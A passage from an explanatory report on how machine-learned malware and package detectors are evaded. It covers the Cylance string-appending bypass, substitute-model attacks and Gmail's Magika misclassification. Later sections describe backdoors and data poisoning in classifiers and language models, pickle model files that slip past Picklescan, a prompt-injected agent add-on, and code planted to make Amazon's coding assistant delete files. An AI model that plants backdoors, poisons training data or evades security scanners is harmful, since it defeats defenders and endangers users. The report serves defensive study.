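The first row comes from a larger set of 15,000 malicious files, and MalConv was a weak detector even before the attack. The last row matters most for real attackers, who may learn only whether a product blocks a file. Thirty of these block-or-allow answers cut the decision trees' recall by about two-thirds, while random data of increasing length had only a slight effect on either model.

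Demetrio and colleagues also uploaded 200 malicious files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, about 47 engines detected each original, 41 detected it with random data added, and 35 detected the version made to evade the decision trees. The effect varied widely among nine well-known products, with recall falling from 93.5% to 30.5% for one and from 83.5% to 73% for another. The attack transferred to some products that the researchers had never queried, but most engines that caught the original also caught the altered file. Kaspersky objected that an average over VirusTotal's engines does not show how the leading products performed, or whether their machine-learned components were what failed. The engines on the site are also not complete products. The attack would not work on a detector that runs the program and monitors its behaviour, because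 the added data never affects that behaviour.

### The Cylance case

In 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, used the same principle against CylancePROTECT, a commercial product from a BlackBerry subsidiary. The product relied heavily on a neural network to recognise malicious programs. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), it stored its model on the customer's computer, where the researchers could take it apart. They found a component that scored any file they gave it, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign.

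The model reduced each program to 7,000 features, many of which depended on text strings in the file. A second mechanism could overrule the model if a program closely resembled one of a few dozen known families, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the game to stop false alarms and had later retrained the model to recognise it as benign. If so, the model might have learned to treat the game's strings as signs of a harmless program.

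They bought the game, extracted the strings from its main program and appended them to a version of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. Its score rose from −852 to +999. They cut the added text from about 5 MB to 60 KB by discarding the strings that the model did not use. Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all of the Center for Internet Security's top ten malware for May 2019, and on 340 (88.54%) of a larger set of 384 malicious files. The researchers also ran several altered hacking tools on computers protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

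SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the bypass took about a week to develop and write up. The researchers published it on 18 July without warning Cylance because they did not consider it a software vulnerability. Three days later, Cylance announced a fix that added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company denied that the bypass was universal, describing it in a statement quoted in SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* as a way past one component "in certain circumstances".

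The two sides also disagreed about how often the method worked. In its 2019 advisory *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, gave the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. It noted that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

According to the advisory, the patch was expected to stop the strings that Skylight Cyber had used, but was unlikely to cover all similar methods. The advisory says the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It cites attacks on neural networks in other fields, but says there was no known public evidence on whether the structure of program files would hinder attackers. The results of Demetrio and colleagues a year later suggest that this structure is not much of an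 obstacle, though they did not test Cylance's revised model. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that its original method still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers could not check this.

### Attacking a copy of the model

A company can keep its model out of attackers' hands by running it on its own servers. Kaspersky's researchers tested how much this helps, using a neural network they described as similar to the one in their product. They trained it on about 300 million files. With the false positive rate set at 0.001%, the network caught about 60% of malware.

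The researchers had full knowledge of the network and evaded it with about 89% of the malicious files by adding only new sections and strings. Adding strings alone worked for 80%, and changing only the statistics of sections worked for 73%. The 89% is not strictly a count of finished, working files, because the attack calculated changes to a compact record of a file's strings and the researchers skipped the step of finding a real string for each change. They found that skipping it made almost no difference.

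The researchers then looked for a single addition that would disguise almost any file, as the game strings had in the Cylance case. An average of the successful sections evaded the network for only 17% of files, and using several such averages raised this to 25–30%. Kaspersky's network was therefore easy to evade one file at a time but had no comparable universal weakness, at least of this type.

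Next they assumed that the attacker could study how the product measures files and scan files with it, but could not obtain the model. They collected new files, labelled them by scanning them with the product, and trained substitute models with different designs. Attacks developed against the substitutes worked about as well on the original network, and sometimes better, although they needed more steps. Keeping the model on a server therefore slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

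Kaspersky points out that its product also monitors how programs behave, applies other rules and models, and sends difficult cases to human analysts, so fooling one network is not the same as evading the product. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, and it did not test the attack against the whole product. Still, in the phishing detector described earlier, other components caught pages that one model had missed.

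The attack on Proofpoint's email filter, which MITRE also catalogues, also used a copy of the filter. The filter attached its scores to emails, and researchers collected enough scores to train a model that imitated it. They used the copy to find which words improved a score, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter rated as safer. An attacker who can see the score can tell whether a failed attempt came close, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer could see only whether a message arrived.

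Attackers can remove material from network traffic more freely than from a program, because removing parts of a program is likely to break it. In the Palo Alto Networks test described earlier, the researchers mainly removed material from malware's command traffic.

### The dispute over gradients

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Anderson had led the reinforcement learning study.

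Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no real incident that resulted from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. The database now includes Skylight Cyber's report, but that describes a test by researchers, who used no gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied the phishing pages described earlier, whose makers relied on simple image edits.

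They also argue that a model is only one piece of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also responds with a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change worked.

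They also argue that researchers measure the effort an attack requires poorly. Papers usually count queries, but in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's approach, even though it looks worse when measured by queries.

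Later work has supported the argument in at least one area. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see or query the model and the features depend heavily on one another. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which draws mainly on MITRE's cases, argues that defenders can often reduce the risk with existing methods from outside machine learning.

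The absence of known incidents is limited evidence that none have occurred, because a defender who finds an altered file usually cannot tell how the attacker chose the alterations, and successful evasion may never be discovered. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not use gradients.

More importantly, an attacker can get the same result without gradients by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. Anderson and colleagues designed their attack this way because they believed that real adversaries systematically probe antivirus engines for blind spots. Facebook can watch for repeated attempts, but an attacker who buys an antivirus product can test malware on a private computer, where the vendor may see little or nothing. According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* (2026), an attacker linked to ransomware used AI tools to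 build malware, test it against commercial security software and revise it. Sophos sells such software, and the attacker's own records do not fully support the success that the tools reported.

The dispute is therefore partly about technique. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients makes one method of evasion less likely, but it is weak evidence of whether they evade machine-learned detectors at all. It does matter when choosing defences, because hiding a model's gradients will not stop an attacker who tests files against the finished product.

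Gradients can also be the easier method in some systems. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, studied how Gmail checks attachments. Running every specialised scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to help identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious PDF sent to a scanner for another file type, without having to fool the PDF scanner.

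Google had published Magika, its file-type detection model, and Gmail used the same version, so an attacker could calculate the model's gradients exactly. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers changed 13 unneeded bytes in each test file, across seven common formats, and Magika misidentified 90% of the files, which still worked as before. They then got a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts.

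That full test used one PDF, and the researchers had to remove its file extension because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner. The PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, but users of other systems might have had to restore the extension. Google has since replaced the version of Magika that Gmail used. The test ended with delivery, so it covered only the first step from a maintainer's mailbox to a compromised package.

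### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the research on Windows malware has used EMBER, a series of public datasets that began in 2017 and came with the decision-tree model that Demetrio and colleagues attacked. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, which covers about 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. It includes Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs.

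The new version also measures more features of each file, including details of its digital signature and 88 kinds of warning or error that can occur when software reads the file's structure. Joyce and colleagues added the warnings because many malicious programs, especially those modified after they were built, do not follow the file format correctly. A careless change meant to evade one feature may therefore show up in another, which makes the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues described a bigger problem for attackers.

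According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the model released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test set at a false positive rate of 1%. The 60% recall of Kaspersky's network isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on different files and at a false positive rate a thousandth as high.

EMBER2024 also has a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files, on which the model's recall is substantially lower. None of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines detected these files when they first appeared. In a second scan at least 30 days later, five or more engines from unrelated companies detected each file. About half of the files are 32-bit Windows programs.

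The set is a useful test because its files got past real products, whereas most academic studies use old malware that the researchers altered. But it does not show why the engines missed the files. Some malware authors may have tested their files against antivirus products before releasing them, while other files may simply have been new. The number of files also can't be used to estimate how often malware evades every engine, because Joyce and colleagues capped the number of ordinary files they included each week but gathered as many challenge files as they could.

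The set also leaves out the malware that evaded detection most successfully. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no engine detected it on the later scan, so any malware still undetected then would count as benign, both in training the model and in measuring its errors.

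## Compromised models and training data as a cause of evasion, 2017 to 2026

The labels in EMBER2024 come from the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, and commercial detectors also learn from files that outsiders supply. An attacker who can tamper with these labels or files can plant a weakness during training instead of searching for one in the finished detector.

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them, so attackers use them to get ordinary malware past the scanners on model-sharing sites.

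### Backdoors in models that pass their tests

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the risks of having someone else train a neural network. The customer either pays a company to train the network or downloads a trained one and adapts it, then tests the result on examples that the trainer has not seen. If none of those examples contains the trigger that activates the backdoor, a network with a backdoor can score as well as one without.

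The researchers planted their backdoors by adding images with the trigger and a false label to the training set. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a small mark in the corner made the network classify each digit as the next one up more than 99% of the time. Its average error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor.

A more realistic test used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three networks, each trained with a different sticker, misclassified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a compromised network classified the sign as a speed limit sign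 with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a customer could remove the backdoor with further training. They took a network trained on US signs and retrained its last layers on unmarked Swedish signs.

| Origin of the Swedish network | Accuracy on unmarked signs | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| US network with a backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
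| US network with a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger made it more damaging but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, which a careful customer might notice.

These networks recognised images, but the same gap in testing would affect anyone who got a malware detector from an untrusted trainer. A backdoor also saves the attacker work later, because they choose the trigger in advance and can reuse it, whereas ordinary evasion often requires a new search for each file.

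### Poisoned malware feeds

Antivirus companies rarely let strangers train their models. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, argue that such companies prefer to train in-house or to rent only the hardware, so the situation in *BadNets* fits them poorly. The data is easier to reach. A detector may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files, and companies get many of them from shared services to which anyone can submit. (Two of the four researchers worked for FireEye, a security company.)

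The attacker cannot choose the labels, because these services label files by running several antivirus engines on them. In Severi and colleagues' attack, the attacker therefore gives harmless programs the same combination of feature values, called a watermark, and submits them. The engines correctly label these programs benign, and a model trained on them learns to treat the watermark as a sign of a harmless program. The attacker later adds the watermark to malware, and the model classifies it as benign.

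The researchers chose the watermark using a method that estimates how far each feature pushes a model towards "malicious" or "benign". They tested the attack mainly on the first EMBER dataset, which has 600,000 labelled training files. The last column below counts only malware that the detector recognised before the attack.

| Detector and attacker | Poisoned share of training files | Marked malware still caught |
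|---|---:|---:|
| Decision trees; any 8 features | 1% | under 3% |
| Neural network; any 32 features | 1% | 5% |
| Decision trees; 17 editable features, model seen only through queries | 1% | 45% |
| Decision trees; 17 editable features, substitute model, a fifth of the data | 1% | 89% |
| The same attacker with more poison | 4% | 60% |
| PDF detector; 30 editable features | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android detector; 30 editable features | 2% | 43% |

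In the first test, the attack changed the detector's accuracy on ordinary files by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so routine testing would probably not have revealed it. But in the first two rows, the attacker could set features to values that may be impossible to produce in a real file. The researchers' tool for altering Windows programs could control only 17 of the 2,351 features, which made the attack much weaker. When they ran the altered programs, all the benign ones kept their benign labels, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked as intended.

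Making the poisoned files harder to find also made the attack less effective. With the 17 editable features, the more effective watermarks were unusual enough for an anomaly detector to find all 6,000 poisoned files, although it also discarded more than 11,000 clean ones. The researchers' stealthier method used combinations of values that already occurred together in benign programs. The anomaly detector then found only 204 of the 6,000 files, but the decision trees still detected 83% of the marked malware, even without any defence.

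Poisoning 1% of the training data is harder for a commercial product than for EMBER. An attacker would need 3 million poisoned programs to reach that share of a training set of 300 million files, the size Kaspersky described. Severi and colleagues did not test whether a smaller share would be enough in a training set that large. The attacker in their study also had to know which features the detector measured.

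MITRE records a case from 2020 in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a surge in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many similar files submitted to VirusTotal within a short time. The files shared a compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had produced them from one original with a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. According to an earlier version of MITRE's entry, preserved on the code-hosting site Hack Liberty as *added VirusTotal case-study*, several vendors began labelling the files as ransomware even though most of them would not run.

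According to the earlier version of the entry, the files poisoned the data that models use to identify the family. However, the files pushed the labels towards "malicious", whereas Severi and colleagues' attack needs files labelled benign. They would more likely cause false alarms or confusion about the family, and neither version reports that any malware later evaded a detector because of them. The case does show that someone can put a large batch of artificial files into a feed that security companies use.

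### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that the model's buyer cannot find by any efficient inspection.

Suppose that a classifier h gives each input x a label of +1 for malicious or −1 for benign. The malicious trainer delivers a different classifier, h̃, and keeps a secret key. For any input x, the key lets the trainer quickly calculate a slightly different input x′ such that

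h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows only polynomially with the classifier's size.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the key. The trainer adds a signature check to an existing classifier. Almost every input fails the check and gets the normal answer, while an input containing a valid signature gets whatever answer the trainer wants. An inspector who can only submit test inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that the modified classifier treats differently from the original.

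This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing examples of altered inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help anyone make a new one. But an inspector who reads the classifier's internal workings might notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

The second construction withstands even that inspection, but it works only for certain simple networks. In one of them, the first layer consists of random numbers and the trainer fits only the final layer to the data. The malicious trainer draws the first layer from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every feature the network calculates, which reverses its answer.

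Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find this backdoor, even with all the weights and training data, unless certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are easier than cryptographers believe. A customer who specified the data and verified every training step would still be exposed if the trainer supplied the random numbers. However, the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

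Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can be undetectable, but their theorem does not cover all backdoors. Gu and colleagues, for example, found neurons in their traffic sign network that responded only to the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' strongest guarantee also does not extend to commonly used deep networks, in which training adjusts every layer, and they call their construction a proof of concept. An attacker using such a backdoor against a malware detector would also have to build a working file with the altered features.

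Both constructions require the attacker to train the model, while someone who poisons a malware feed controls only some of the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning alone would probably leave detectable traces, and cite a statistical test called spectral signatures. Severi and colleagues had tried an adapted version of this test, which found fewer than 1,000 of their 6,000 poisoned files. A backdoor may therefore escape the available tests even if it has not been proven undetectable.

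A customer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs and that gradient-based training cannot change. However, a customer who tried to adapt such a network to a new task might become suspicious when training had no effect. Another approach is to average the classifier's outputs over many randomly altered copies of each input. This can neutralise a backdoor if the random changes are much larger than the attacker's changes to the input, but larger random changes also make the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows their size can plan for them.

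### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Some newer detectors use large language models, which few security companies train from scratch. The models' developers train them largely on text from the public web, where an attacker may be able to publish or change pages. Earlier research on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they usually train on more text.

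Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

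The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Reaching 0.1% of the larger model's training text would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

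Researchers had already shown one way to get such material into training data. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the content themselves. According to MITRE, researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere bought expired domains that appeared in ten such datasets. They could have served poisoned data to anyone who downloaded the datasets later, but they only counted the requests.

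Souly and colleagues did not test a model used for security, and producing gibberish is much simpler than misjudging malicious code. Their closest experiment used fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, to make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. A trigger can therefore override a judgement that a model otherwise makes correctly, but it remains untested whether a few hundred poisoned documents could make an AI code reviewer approve malware.

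The backdoor may also fade with further training. In another experiment, the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly it did so depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They tried only three mixtures, too few to explain why the speed differed.

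### Model files that carry ordinary malware

An attacker who publishes a model may not need to change how it classifies anything, because the model file can carry traditional malware. MITRE's *Model* entry, on supply chain compromise through models, covers both such malware and adversarial techniques. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* entry describes the same route for delivering a poisoned model, either a new one or an altered version of an existing one.

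Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. The program that loads the file follows these instructions, which can call functions that start other programs or connect to the internet, so opening the file can be enough to run malware. Other formats can have similar problems. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe custom layers in Keras, a machine-learning library, that can also run code when a model is loaded. Keras added a safe mode, but an attacker can bypass it with a model file in an older format that the library still accepts.

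Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The site checks pickle files with Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were not on the list.

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, which sells scanning for software supply chains, explained how the malware in the Hugging Face case mentioned earlier had got past Picklescan. Each of the two model files had code near the start that gave an attacker remote control of the computer, followed by broken instructions. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, while Python runs each instruction as it reaches it. When ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless file, Picklescan warned about the intact version but reported only an error for a damaged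 version, although the code in the damaged version still ran.

The models were also in an unusual compression format, which ReversingLabs considered a likely reason the scanner missed them. The format prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so a user who followed the usual steps would not have run the malware. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a finished attack. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. MITRE's *Corrupt AI Model* entry covers deliberate damage of this kind.

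Most such scanners, like Picklescan, use rules, so these cases involve evading a security control but not an AI model, even though the files contain AI models. The evasion depended only on the scanner and Python reading a file differently.

Fixing one such difference does not remove the underlying problem. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes Hugging Face's scanner as combining lists of allowed and forbidden elements, and argues that such lists are inevitably incomplete. *ShadowPickle* (July 2026) presented further pickle attacks designed to evade model scanners.

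A malicious model is less likely to evade several scanners than one. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that Hugging Face would show VirusTotal's results alongside those of other scanners. Russ McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends two other tools, ModelScan and Fickling. He also advises scanning a model again just before deployment, in case someone has altered it in storage.

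A scanner that looks for dangerous code does not check whether the model has a backdoor. The backdoors in *BadNets* were in the network's weights, and a file with only those weights would have no malicious code. Testing how the model behaves can also miss hidden behaviour if the customer tests only the uncompressed version, because Smith and Ingram cite research in which compressing a model activates such behaviour.

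### Components that turn malicious after gaining users

Attackers can also avoid early checks by publishing a legitimate model, dataset or tool, waiting for people to adopt it, and then releasing a malicious update. MITRE calls this an *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*. It exploits the fact that organisations often examine a component more closely when they first consider it than when they update it. The npm email tool described earlier followed this pattern.

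Such an attack requires evasion, in the sense used here, only if a scanner checks every version. The first version passes because it is harmless, and if nobody scans the update, the attacker has no detector to deceive. Even then, the attacker may benefit from the component's good record, because a reviewer who trusts the component may be slower to act on a warning.

Some attackers may not need to wait for a component to build a reputation. In January 2026 a researcher published an add-on for ClawdBot, an AI agent now called OpenClaw, in a public registry. The add-on contained a prompt injection, and MITRE reports that 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The researcher used the access only to warn them.

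An intruder can also make a trusted component malicious without its publisher's knowledge. An intruder added malicious code to Amazon's coding assistant on 13 July 2025, and Amazon released it to users four days later. Amazon identified the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn the release by 25 July. The code was meant to make the assistant delete files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from running.

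## Machine-learned detectors of malicious packages, 2020 to 2026

Checking every version of every package would make it harder to slip malicious updates through, but registries receive far more code than people can read. In 2022, PyPI was getting about 20,000 new releases a week and was run by a handful of volunteers. It had already tried automated detection.

### PyPI's scanning pilot

The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind PyPI, started the project in December 2019. The notes of the first meeting, *PyPI Project Kickoff* (2019), list tolerance for false positives among the unsettled questions. In February 2020 developers added a system that could run many kinds of malware check on new packages. They deployed only one check, which applied four rules to setup.py, a file whose code runs when a user installs a package. Each rule looked for a type of suspicious instruction, such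 as one that opens a network connection.

Two years later the administrators turned the system off. Vu, Newman and Meyers, who all worked for the supply chain security company Chainguard, interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher to find out why (*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, 2022). The interviewees said that an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Removing about 20 malicious packages a week, at roughly a minute each, already took up that time and left none for false alarms.

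Vu and colleagues then ran PyPI's rules on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. The table shows how often the rules raised at least one alert.

| Packages | Scanning setup.py only | Scanning all Python files |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 58.9% | 85.7% |
| Benign, popular | 33.2% | 94.2% |
| Benign, random | 14.9% | 67.8% |

If ordinary releases resemble the random packages, the check would have raised nearly 3,000 false alarms a week, or about 50 hours of work at one minute per alarm. Scanning every file caught more malware, but it flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones, probably because popular packages contain much more code.

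A stricter threshold did not help. No malicious package triggered more than three alerts in setup.py, while one benign package triggered 45. Requiring four alerts would have missed all the malware and still produced false alarms.

The maintainers interviewed wanted a false positive rate of at most 0.001% for a check that runs after publication, and an even lower one for a check that blocks uploads. They cared less about missed malware. Many malicious packages had almost no real downloads, and the maintainers believed that a skilled attacker could always get past a scanner. They wanted a scanner mainly to remove frequent, crude attacks.

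Security companies and independent researchers took over the scanning. They run their own tools on PyPI, sort through the false alarms and report what they find, partly for the publicity. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a button for reporting a project as malware, and PyPI (2024) later described a quarantine for reported projects, which gave administrators an alternative to deleting them. Since August 2023, according to Socket, which sells package scanning, PyPI has resolved over 90% of malware reports within 24 hours.

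### The same functions for different purposes

Package detectors use four main methods. Some apply written rules to the code and the package's description, as PyPI's pilot did and Datadog's widely used GuardDog does. Others run the package in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the package does. A third group extracts features from the package and passes them to a model trained on labelled examples. The newest tools give the code to a language model, which an attacker may try to mislead with text written for the model. Only the last two methods rely on machine learning, so GuardDog, like Picklescan, is a detector but not an AI model.

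All four must distinguish harmful packages from harmless ones that call the same functions. A function that starts another program can run a build tool or give an intruder control of the computer. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two PyPI packages that convert data to text and prepare it for a web request. One fetches images from a server on the user's own computer, while the other sends a stranger a file listing the computer's accounts. GuardDog and two other rule-based tools flagged the harmless package as malicious.

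Detectors therefore need evidence of purpose. A rule can require that data flow from a sensitive file to the network, which is more suspicious than file access or network access alone. A sandbox records real behaviour, but some malware checks where it is running and does nothing in a sandbox. *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes ransomware that sleeps if the computer has little memory, as sandboxes often do. The paper's tool forces a program to run both branches of every such check. Combined with a language model, it found 212 previously unknown malicious packages during 90 days on PyPI.

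Tools that read code without running it are vulnerable to obfuscation, which disguises code or the text inside it. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool can't simply flag all obfuscated code, because legitimate developers also obfuscate programs to protect them from copying.

### Altering packages to lower their scores

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such disguises help against a learned detector. The researchers worked at the software company SAP, the French research institute EURECOM and the supply chain security vendor Endor Labs. Their best detector used gradient-boosted decision trees, as did the model released with EMBER. Its features included counts of 215 security-related functions, suspicious sequences of those functions, and measures of how random the text in the code looked.

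The detector was trained and tested on MalwareBench, which contains 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign Python packages. The attack used six kinds of change that preserve a package's functionality. Some hid web addresses and commands by encoding or splitting them, while others renamed functions, added code that does nothing, or rewrote a function call in an equivalent form. A search program tried combinations of these changes on each malicious package and kept the ones that lowered the detector's score. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

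| Detector | Original malware | Altered malware |
|---|---:|---:|
| GuardDog (rules) | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Single decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| Gradient-boosted trees after adversarial training | 95.64% | 86.81% |

Montaruli and colleagues altered malicious packages from the training set, added some of the altered versions to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrained the detector. This adversarial training raised recall on altered malware to about 3.6 times its earlier level without reducing recall on the original malware.

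The search program attacked the retrained detector from scratch, so the detector could not succeed just by memorizing its training packages. But the training and test packages used the same six kinds of change. The result therefore shows that the detector can withstand new combinations of those changes, but not how it would handle other kinds. The attack was also unusually well informed because the program could see its packages' scores, which a registry need not show publishers.

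### From a test set to a live registry

Montaruli and colleagues next ran both versions of the detector on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. Recall at the same false positive rate fell from about 95% to 68%, although nobody was attacking this detector. Of 354 known malicious releases, the original version caught 242 and the adversarially trained version caught 246.

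Even this gain of four is uncertain, because the researchers used these live results to choose the best of ten versions, each trained with a different amount of altered malware. The other nine caught fewer malicious releases than the original detector, and the one trained on all the altered malware caught 146. A second trial, over 37 days in spring 2025, is better evidence because the researchers had already chosen the version to test. After both detectors had also trained on data from the first trial, the adversarially trained one caught 180 of 216 malicious releases and the ordinary one caught 167.

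The gain was small because few of the packages used the changes that the detector had learned to resist. In the first trial, the two detectors together found 254 malicious packages, of which 66 had at least one of these changes and 31 had more than one. The adversarially trained detector found 65 of the 66, compared with 59 for the original, but it found two fewer of the other 188. These counts leave out the 100 malicious releases that both detectors missed, so the changes may have been more common than these figures indicate.

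False alarms were a bigger problem. The adversarially trained detector produced these results over the 80 days:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious releases | 246 | 108 | 354 |
| Benign releases | 1,210 | 120,832 | 122,042 |

Precision was 246 out of 1,456, or 16.9%, and there were about 15 false alarms a day. The general formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π)),

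where r is recall, a is the false positive rate and π is the share of inputs that are malicious, known as the base rate. On PyPI, r was 69.5%, a was about 1%, and π was only 0.29%. In MalwareBench, π is 49%. With the same r and a, precision there would be about 98.5%.

At a minute per alarm, the live results would take an administrator just over two hours a week, about six times the available 20 minutes. A higher threshold would reduce the work. In the second trial, the final detector gave these results at different settings:

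| False positive rate | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% |

Montaruli and colleagues recommend a false positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI and argue that this setting fits the 20 minutes a week that administrators have for reviewing alerts. The false alarms alone would take about 15 minutes, but administrators must also review the correct alerts to tell the two apart, which brings the total to about 33 minutes. The rate is also 100 times higher than the 0.001% that PyPI's maintainers had asked for, and the detector misses more than half of the malware.

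A company has an easier task because it uses only a small part of the registry. Montaruli and colleagues monitored 584 packages that a multinational software company depended on. These packages had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At the threshold that gave a 10% false positive rate on PyPI as a whole, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or just over one a day, which was a manageable workload. None of the releases was malicious, so the trial did not show whether the detector would have stopped an attack.

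### Eleven detectors on npm malware

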